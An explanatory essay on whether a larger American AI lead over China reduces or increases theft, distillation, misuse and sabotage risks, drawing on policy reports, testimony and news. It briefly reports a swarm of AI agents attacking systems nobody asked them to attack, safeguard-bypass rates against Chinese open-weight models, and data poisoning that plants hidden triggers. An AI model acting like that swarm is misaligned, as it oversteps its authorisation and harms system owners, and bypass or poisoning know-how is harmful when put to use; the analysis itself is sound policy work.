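# Does a larger AI lead make a country safer, or a bigger target for theft and misuse?

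## What an AI lead consists of and what can be taken from it

An AI lead, or gap, is how far one country's best artificial intelligence is ahead of another's, usually stated in months of progress. The United States holds the lead, and China is its closest rival. According to the research group Epoch AI, American developers have built every model at the frontier of AI capabilities since 2023. People who work on AI policy disagree about how a larger lead affects the country that has it. Some think it makes the country safer because it gives the leader time, money and bargaining power. Others think each added month makes the leader's models and methods more worth stealing and more tempting to use for hostile purposes.

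The disagreement matters in late 2026 because much American policy aims to widen the lead, and if a wider lead draws more thieves, some of what these policies gain will end up with the rival. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian writes that several people in Washington told her the US needs stricter export controls (government limits on selling chips, equipment or model access abroad) and stronger measures against copying, so that it would be far enough ahead to slow down for safety. She asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) also wants slower development, along with firm export controls and no authoritarian state building advanced AI first. Amodei's company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to harden security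 around it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The parts of a lead

The most visible part of an AI lead is the frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one produces a file of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Copying the file costs almost no money and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft.

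An AI lead also includes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for building and training models. These are found in code, internal documents and researchers' memories, and some are short enough to fit on a page.

Compute, the chips and computing time needed to train and run models, is harder to take because chips can't be copied like files. A rival has to make chips, buy them, smuggle them or rent time on them, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Chinese companies doing all four. The US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, but its advantage in compute that labs can use is only about 16-fold, because so much of China's supply comes from American chips. Renting is the biggest channel. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data, planning to train a model on rented servers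 there and fly home with it. Governments can limit these channels in ways they can't limit the spread of ideas.

Skilled people are part of the lead and can leave, though so far most have stayed. Qian notes that of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Salaries at Chinese labs are roughly an eighth of those at American ones, and DeepSeek, probably the best-known Chinese lab, had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Hiring someone away also moves their skill, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

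Training data is also part of an AI lead, and some of it is for sale. Frontier labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and practice environments (software settings in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results). Sellers often offer the same products to everyone months later at a much lower price, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out.

### What a rival can take, and what it still lacks

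Weight theft means copying a model's weights without permission. It is the most complete loss a developer can suffer in one event, because the thief gets the finished model, with all the compute, data and skill that went into it, and pays for none of the training. The thief can also remove the safeguards, as users can with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* covers an analysis in which the UK's AI Security Institute warned that users can strip out these models' protections, share copies and run them beyond anyone's control.

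Someone who steals a model's weights does not gain the ability to make the next model, because the file contains no record of how the developer produced it. The thief also needs chips to run the model, and a country short of chips can run it for fewer users and fewer tasks. The stolen copy becomes outdated as the leader develops better models. How hard the weights are to steal depends on the developer's defences, which the research organisation RAND grades from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker they can withstand.

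Stealing methods, by contrast, gives the thief knowledge that could improve every model it trains from then on, but no working model. The thief still has to supply the compute, the data and people with enough experience to make the methods work at full scale.

Methods also spread without theft. According to Epoch AI, researchers gossip and change jobs, and labs rebuild advances from public information. Knowing that something is possible also helps, because other labs then put effort into it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem at length before answering, and several labs followed with their own. So stealing a method only gets it to the thief sooner, perhaps by years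 for some secrets but probably by months for many.

Distillation is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The copier sends the stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and any reasoning that comes with them, and trains its own model to imitate them. Distillation requires only accounts, not a break-in, and Chinese labs have done it on a huge scale. The copier's model then behaves more like the leader's in the areas the copier asked about. The copier doesn't get the weights or the methods, and it must already have a decent model of its own and the chips to train it. It also can't copy models that the leader keeps to itself, because it can't query them.

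The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation reduces the US lead over China by about six and a half months, and ChinaTalk sets out the reasoning. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, a 16-fold compute advantage should put the US about 13 months ahead without distillation. 80,000 Hours likens the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The arithmetic fits if every doubling of compute is worth the same number of months. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each is worth 3.25 months, and six and a half months is two doublings, or a factor of four. The estimate is based on scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's own experiments with distilling its R1 model, and the true figure could be some way off.

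ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind the leader meets less wind. The term covers distillation, theft, published research, secondhand data and gossip. According to ChinaTalk, China would be 13 or 14 months behind without drafting.

Misuse is harmful use of a model by someone who has access to it, which can be through an ordinary paid account. It differs from theft because the user takes nothing from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies which indicate that criminals and groups associated with states are using AI tools in cyber operations. Someone working through an account has the model's abilities only for as long as the account lasts. The provider keeps the model and can refuse requests, watch for patterns of misuse and cut the user off.

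Those limits no longer apply once anyone can freely download a model with similar abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattack tools by itself, and gave it first to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported strong abilities of the same kind in GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so the contrast calls for some caution. But against this kind of misuse, the American lead provided a few months' warning, after which attackers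 could use GLM-5.3 without breaking into an American company or even opening an account with one.

### How far ahead the United States is

According to Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, Amodei wrote in his November 2026 essay that American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In June, David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. These are broad judgements, and both men had positions to defend.

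Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. To measure the gap between the two countries, Epoch takes a Chinese model's score and looks up when the American frontier first reached it. By this method, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The data for that comparison end in December 2025. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the second half of 2026, is newer but covers only cyber skills. It places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models (those whose weights their developers keep private) of six to seven months earlier.

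Other estimates range from almost nothing to a year, and much of the variation comes from the choice of test. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, from June 2026, reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret questions. He thinks this is because Chinese labs, perhaps unintentionally, "teach to the test". The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, further than DeepSeek's own report implied. However, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 beat a two-month-old OpenAI model on an exam of office work that was too new for GLM-5.2 to have been prepared for it.

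The apparent size of a lead also depends on when it is measured, because labs release models in jumps. A comparison made the week after a big release is weak evidence of the trend. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 and the usual US lead of six to 12 months seemed to have collapsed. By late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* described a gap that might reach nine months. On the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model 47, though the firm had recently changed its method in a way that put Chinese models somewhat further behind.

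Some widely repeated figures give the US lead over China as a difference in scores rather than in months. Stanford's AI Index declared the gap "effectively closed" because the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported, and Bloomberg Intelligence found a record-low 6% in June, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. Converting a score gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. On Epoch's index, the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024, so an eight-point gap should equal about seven months. Yet when Epoch compared open-weight with closed models from January 2026 onward, it found an eight-point gap and a lag of only four months. The most likely reason is that the frontier had been rising faster than its earlier trend, or in bigger steps.

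Even a lead given in months can be measured in two ways. Epoch measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country takes to develop the same capabilities as another, which also depends on how fast the follower is moving. If the follower is seven months behind and improves at half the leader's speed, it will need 14 months to reach the point where the leader stands today. A chip shortage that slowed the follower could therefore lengthen the wait well before the effect showed up in Epoch's measure.

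All of these measurements use models that outsiders can test. American companies often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while ChinaTalk's evidence suggests that Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, raising Epoch's seven months to nine. That is one person's guess, but an upward adjustment seems right, and the hidden part of the lead is probably growing. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Some doubt remains because China may have hidden models too. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that it would be "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise.

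In the months before a model's release, thieves also have a more advanced target. Covino and Delaney argue in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* that unreleased models are the real frontier of American AI and that their theft is the main danger to US interests. Outsiders cannot distill an unreleased model, but they can steal its weights, and a successful thief would have a model more capable than any on the public market.

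### What "safer" means, and what "ahead" means

People who argue about whether a lead makes a country safer often mean different things by "safer". They may mean that rivals attempt fewer thefts, or that the country is in a better position after any losses. They may also mean that its expected losses are smaller, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage when one does. Tim Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want a longer American lead to have more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations, which is a claim about position. The warning that a lead makes a country a target is, on its face, a claim about attempts.

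A larger AI lead can make a country both safer and a bigger target, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country six months ahead faces ten serious theft attempts a year. Each has a 10% chance of success, and the country loses two months of its lead each time one succeeds. Its expected loss is two months, which leaves it four months ahead. Now suppose a 12-month lead draws 20 attempts, each with the same 10% chance of success, and the country loses three months each time one succeeds. The expected loss rises to six months, but the country is still six months ahead, two more than with the smaller lead. If it also spent some of its wealth on security and cut the chance of success to 3%, its expected loss would fall to 1.8 months, slightly less than that of the country with the smaller lead.

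Measuring a lead in months leaves out some kinds of harm, though. If a thief uses a stolen model to shut down a hospital's computers, it doesn't help the hospital that the model's maker is still a year ahead.

The best model is the one most worth copying, whether it leads by one month or 12. Qian observes that China has stayed months behind on general benchmarks despite every warning that it was catching up, so the US has mostly had to choose between a smaller lead and a larger one. Evidence that spies target American labs therefore doesn't by itself show that a larger lead attracts more theft, because being first could explain it. Showing that the size of the lead matters would require finding that theft rises when the gap widens and falls when it narrows. Even that pattern would be hard to interpret, because the models have also been improving. A model that can find flaws in critical software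 would be worth stealing for that ability even if the thief's own best model were only a month behind.

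## The view that a larger lead attracts more theft and misuse

Few people defend this view as a whole. Writers on lab security, export controls and nuclear strategy have argued for parts of it, and several of them also want the American lead to grow.

### A bigger prize

A stolen model saves the thief the time it would have needed to build an equally good one, which is about a month for a country one month behind and about two years for a country two years behind. It also saves the thief the cost of every training run between its own best model and the stolen one. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, put the cost of a frontier training run at close to $1 billion. Such a run also needs chips that the US tries to keep from its rivals. They argue that a rival facing these obstacles could find stealing a finished American model far more attractive than building one from scratch.

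A thief gains more by stealing a model before its public release, because one that waits remains a follower. Covino and Delaney think Beijing would use a stolen unreleased model in military and cyber operations and to speed up its own AI research. They also describe a "take and transfer" approach, in which Chinese developers steal a large model and then distill it into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. That would partly get around the chip shortage, which otherwise limits what a thief can do with a stolen model.

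The gain from stealing a leader's methods can grow faster than the lead itself. RAND estimates, based on language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that rate holds, a thief whose methods are *g* months out of date can steal the current ones and cut its compute needs by a factor of 2^(*g*/8). A thief eight months behind would need half as much compute, and one two years behind would need an eighth.

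Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder estimate in 2024. In the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that stealing American algorithmic secrets would help China as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. At RAND's rate of progress, better methods take about 27 months to cut the computing power needed tenfold. Chinese models have trailed the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and seven months of progress would be worth less than a doubling of computing power. Aschenbrenner's estimate therefore holds only if American methods are years ahead. He expected that to happen once labs stopped publishing their advances, but the overall gap has not grown nearly that large.

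He worries most about the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. Even if China's own models were far behind, it could use many copies of the stolen one to develop better models, and he thinks any American lead, however large, would then vanish. Delaney and Acharya add that China's energy supply and its willingness to build at scale could put it ahead.

Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that until recently China had limited reasons to steal AI (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). He thinks this is changing because the best models now give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic was also keeping its Mythos model from the public at the time, so China could learn its capabilities only by stealing it. AI companies also had a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software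 vulnerabilities, which a spy could use without stealing a model.

Lohn also warns Americans not to assume that China is as focused on frontier models as they are. Chinese companies mostly compete to reach as many users as possible with cheap models that are good enough. Beijing also has reasons to distrust American models. Researchers have shown that 250 documents in the training data are enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and Lohn notes that code leaked from Anthropic contained a routine for poisoning models built to copy its product. A country that stole a model would have to consider that it might contain hidden behavior. He calls China's incentives to steal "mixed", which seems right, although a distrustful government might still want a stolen model to study or to use for attacks.

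### Fewer legal ways to catch up

The US widens its lead partly by making it hard for China to get chips, and this may push China towards theft. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes how export controls left China with a large and growing shortage of computing power. Besides smuggling, renting and making chips, the Chinese government and developers have responded by spying on companies and distilling American models. Distillation is especially useful to a country short of chips because American servers do much of the computing.

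Stealing a model is a substitute for buying the chips to develop one, so a company that can't buy all the chips it wants has more reason to risk theft. The same goes for distillation. If American developers managed to stop it, the Chinese labs that had relied on it would have to do more of their own research or find another way to get the leader's research.

Controls can't be the original cause of Chinese espionage, though. Lohn traces China's hacking of American companies and agencies back more than twenty years, including the Titan Rain attacks on the government and defence contractors and Operation Aurora, which took intellectual property from technology companies in 2009. The broad American controls on AI chips date from 2022, so at most they gave China a new target and a stronger motive for espionage it was already conducting.

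The US loosened its chip controls late in 2025, but in April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not bought any of the chips it was now allowed to buy. Lohn attributes this to Beijing wanting to build up its domestic chip market, even if that means temporary shortages. The lack of purchases also counts against the idea that the Chinese state steals because it lacks legal chips, since one would then expect it to buy them when allowed. Chinese companies may see things differently from their government, since they have smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips.

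Export controls probably increase the temptation to steal, but nobody has shown by how much. That doesn't mean the US should drop them. Covino and Delaney list the controls among the reasons the US may keep or extend its lead, and conclude that the US should protect its models better.

### Fear of being dominated

A country that expects a rival's lead to end in its own subjugation may take risks it would otherwise refuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this fear. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might invent new weapons so quickly that even a nuclear-armed rival could not resist, and the rival could not rely on promises of peaceful use. The rival would therefore try to sabotage the project before it was finished.

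*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which each state knows that rivals would sabotage a bid for AI dominance, which is supposed to discourage it from making one. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. It describes how rivals could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, such as having insiders tamper with a model's weights or training data, and then to open attacks on data centres. A saboteur can use the same access as a thief. Delaney and Acharya point out that someone inside a lab's systems could corrupt a model that the lab then uses to train later ones, passing the damage on to them.

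In this theory, the size of the lead matters directly. Commenting on a critique of MAIM by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, someone writing as one of the paper's authors says that the danger to a state comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, however advanced either one is. If both sides were confident that the gap would stay small, they would have less reason to sabotage each other. The commenter adds that stealing weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it shrinks the gap.

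A lead of the same number of months can also become more frightening to a rival if AI progress speeds up. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. If this made progress ten times as fast, a six-month lead would contain as much progress as five years at the old pace, and a rival that had previously tolerated a six-month lead might no longer do so.

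Other writers share the fear without adopting the theory. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report from FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort while it still could. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers a forecast that if attacks knocked American data centres offline, China would probably delay shipments of the parts needed to repair them, especially if it believed the US was on the brink of superintelligence.

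Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that a frightened rival would go through with sabotage. AI improves gradually, with no event as recognisable as a nuclear launch, so a rival never has an obvious moment to strike. The sabotage might fail, because the developer could rebuild or move its training elsewhere. An attack could also start a war. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation.

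Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that rivals can't see each other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or miss a dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone, because a country that gives up its AI project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

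In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that many of these objections judge MAIM as if it worked by retaliation. A state that sabotages a project before it is finished doesn't need to survive a first strike, and fear of sabotage can deter the developer even when nobody can prove who was responsible. They also expect governments to take notice, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology.

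Most of this dispute is about whether the threat of sabotage would hold the leader back. Even if it didn't, a larger lead could still attract attacks, and a leader that ignored the threat might suffer more of them. The danger of nuclear escalation is a better reason to doubt that attacks would follow, but it applies much more to missile strikes and destructive hacking than to secretly copying a file. A frightened government would have good reason to try theft first, because it could deny the theft and success would narrow the gap at once. Arnold notes that a state that spies on a rival's project to monitor it is already well placed to steal from it.

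A larger lead may provoke worse responses than theft. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. If they are right, a leader whose models were impossible to steal could face a greater risk of attack.

Some analysts agree that the fear is dangerous but propose other responses to it. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think the belief that the first country to build human-level AI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage helps drive a risky race. They want the US to make its AI industry resilient, which would help deter attacks and keep them from disrupting American progress. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining resilience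 with mutual restraint and reassurance, instead of making threats of preventive war.

### More dangerous things to steal

The better a model is, the more harm a thief can do with it. Matheny (2023), who led RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Artificial Intelligence*, that he lost sleep over the use of AI to develop cyberweapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences. He thought the models involved would most likely be stolen from the US or built with American technology.

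A US government warning suggests what such a prize might be. On December 2, 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's own, warned of a "significant threat" to encryption, the scrambling of data so that only someone with the key can read it. Leading AI companies had privately told the government about unknown weaknesses in encryption systems in use today, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA told the operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to stronger standards.

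Nobody has said publicly what the weaknesses are or which companies found them. An American official said only that they were separate from a highly theoretical result Anthropic had published two days earlier. The NSA and two other government bodies issued a calmer joint statement saying that recent AI advances did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption now in use. The discovery could therefore be anything from a serious break to an early warning.

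If the code-breaking method is serious, it would be unusually worth stealing. It could be short enough to carry in a document, whereas a thief who takes a model's weights needs a great many chips to run the model at scale. The thief might also be able to use the method right away, since the NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses as AI and quantum computing threaten*. CBS adds that any code-breaking methods the labs discover may be vulnerable to theft. In the same week, the Financial Times reported gaps in the security of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Daily Sabah.

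A larger lead would make a discovery like this more tempting to steal. The leader's secret stays exclusive until a rival's own models find the same weakness, or until everyone has upgraded and the secret is worthless. A rival that is a month behind can wait, but for one that is two years behind, most of the useful period could pass before its own models found the weakness, and theft might be its only way to benefit.

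The same reasoning applies to misuse through ordinary accounts. When the lead is small, a hostile government can do almost the same things with a domestic model, out of sight of American companies. As the lead grows, the American model may be the only one good enough, which makes it worth opening accounts under false names and risking discovery.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, combines several of these pressures. In it, export controls have left China short of chips, and its leaders realise that they are falling behind OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, a model that is already speeding up OpenBrain's research, and the US responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project. The scenario illustrates how a chip shortage, a valuable model and fear could lead to a theft, but it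 is not evidence that they will, because its events are fictional.

### Being ahead and being far ahead

Most of the support for this view shows only that spies target leaders. At a congressional hearing in July 2026, Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said that China's spy ministry would now be looking at frontier model companies (Defense One, 2026). He is very likely right, but the ministry would probably be looking at them even if the American lead were half as long.

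Covino and Delaney link the danger to a shrinking lead, writing that internal models will become attractive targets as China rapidly catches up. One possible reason is that a country close behind has the skills and equipment to use what it steals. If so, a larger lead could make theft less rewarding.

Lohn's testimony also fits poorly with the idea that the size of the lead drives theft. He thinks China's motives for theft have recently grown, yet he puts Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones, much the same gap as in earlier years. He points to models becoming useful for hacking and to a company keeping one of the best from the public, and neither change depends on the size of the lead.

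The argument about export controls has a similar gap, because it applies to only one way of getting ahead. If the US extended its lead by hiring better researchers or having better ideas, China could still buy as many chips as before. Only the argument from fear depends mainly on the size of the lead, and it rests on a theory about how governments would behave in a situation none has yet faced.

Even that fear may not grow with the actual gap. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought Beijing had not yet grasped how important advanced AI would be, and that its spies would try much harder once it did. A widening American lead might convince Beijing, but so might a breakthrough in a Chinese lab, in which case spying would increase as the lead shrank.

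## The view that a larger lead makes a country safer

People who want the United States further ahead mostly expect spies to come after its models. They think the time, better tools and bargaining power that a lead brings outweigh the thefts it attracts, and that a country with a small lead faces the same spies anyway. Anthropic argues for this view in public. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), Chhabra, the company's head of national security, urged a Senate subcommittee to help keep the American lead as large as possible.

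### Time to be careful

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two versions of that year. In the first, Washington has cracked down on smuggled chips, rented foreign servers and distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further ahead. China would not match an American advance as big as Mythos until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic calls this "breathing room" in which democracies can set rules for the technology. In the second version, Washington has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China gets more out of its slightly weaker models because its government has pushed them into the economy and the army faster.

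Anthropic thinks a close race is bad for safety. Companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate in case they fall behind. A country with a one-year lead could spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead. Anthropic also says that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, so it matters who leads. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025. In a US government test that used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

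In September, Anthropic's chief executive made the argument about time more urgent in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That incident involved Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend.

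According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed any further. He therefore wants to widen the American lead over the next three to five years with chip controls, better security at AI companies and measures against distillation.

He wants a year or two, but he puts the US lead over China at six to 12 months most of the time. Even if the US used its whole lead, it might not get the time he thinks it needs. It would need the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's first scenario, or it would have to get China to slow down too.

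ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shrink the American lead less than this suggests. If American labs held new models back for six months longer, Chinese labs would also wait six months longer for models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. If each doubling of compute adds a little over three months to the lead, American labs could give up half their compute and lose only those three months or so. Both calculations assume that the past relationship between compute and progress holds, and the first also assumes that Chinese labs keep relying heavily on American models.

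Others think no realistic lead would be long enough. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The US is nowhere near that far ahead, so he wants it to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to get a deal with China. If China refused, he thinks the US should resume as slowly as it could without losing. A lead would still be useful under this plan because a larger one would let the US go more slowly.

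### What Anthropic did with six weeks

Anthropic's delay to its next model is the clearest recent case of a leading company deliberately giving up part of its lead. Amodei announced at the end of November that pretraining, the first stage of training, would begin in January instead of November, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

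Anthropic's security work looks substantial. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which should make weights and methods harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects.

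The delay does very little to slow AI, though, because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits. Lifland estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, although he thinks his group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic is also experimenting with a rule that should matter more, under which it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Lifland expects that following this rule throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

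Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, well short of a year or two, because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock also use the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland that these measures gain months at most isn't independent confirmation.

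The small effect on capabilities could support the case for a larger lead. If Lifland is right, Anthropic got six weeks to improve its security and gave up only a few days of progress. Even a developer with a small lead could presumably lose a few days and stay ahead. Rebuilding data centres to withstand a determined foreign government would take much longer, and a developer might do that work only if it had a lead of a year or two.

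Outsiders can't check how real the delay was because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. However, the company had already told investors in an October filing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. Tech Trenches believes the schedule did change in some way, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway.

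Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventive controls, which still seemed to be missing. The security work Anthropic has described since then partly meets this demand, but Adler also wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify.

### Fixing weaknesses first

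A country with the best models can use them to find flaws in its own software before an attacker has anything as good. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos, fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in one month as they had in an average month of 2025. AI companies can also search for flaws in the systems that guard their model weights, so a lead can help a country protect its models from theft.

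This advantage lasts about as long as the lead. A seven-month lead gives defenders about seven months to find the flaws, write the fixes and get people to install them. A browser can update itself overnight, but a water company or hospital may take far longer, so a two-year lead would protect many more organisations like these. The advantage would end early if a rival stole the model, and software fixes can't stop an employee from taking a bribe to help steal it.

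A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic compared the arrival of Mythos to an opponent mounting a "fully automatic Gatling gun" while China was still sharpening its swords. Anthropic cites the remark as a sign of how far ahead the US is. Fear of this kind might also lead a rival to steal Mythos.

### Leverage over a rival

Anthropic also expects a leader to deter attacks and negotiate better terms. In its first scenario, an "overwhelming AI advantage" gives the US leverage over Beijing on AI rules, strategic competition and trade. Amodei hopes a wider lead would make room for limits on AI that both countries accept. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he would start with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A speed limit on self-improving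 AI might come later. Any deal would need either strong verification or terms so limited that cheating couldn't give one side a decisive military advantage.

Hardware is the most obvious source of leverage. Chhabra told the subcommittee that China spent more than $400 billion on imported semiconductors in 2024, more than it spent on any other good, including oil. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines needed to make the most advanced chips at scale, and it can't legally sell them to China. The US government could offer to relax such restrictions or threaten to tighten them. Anthropic also wants Congress to make clear that large-scale unauthorised distillation is illegal, and to punish the companies that do it.

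So far the US has made little use of this leverage against copying. As of September 2026, the Trump administration had held back from sanctioning Chinese companies found to have systematically distilled American models, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. One reason is that China has leverage too. It dominates the supply of rare earths, which go into missiles and drones, and American data centres rely on many Chinese parts. When China restricted rare earths, Trump retreated from tariffs of more than 100%. An AI lead gives the US one strong source of leverage in a much larger negotiation, but threatening to punish theft won't deter it if Beijing expects Washington to back down.

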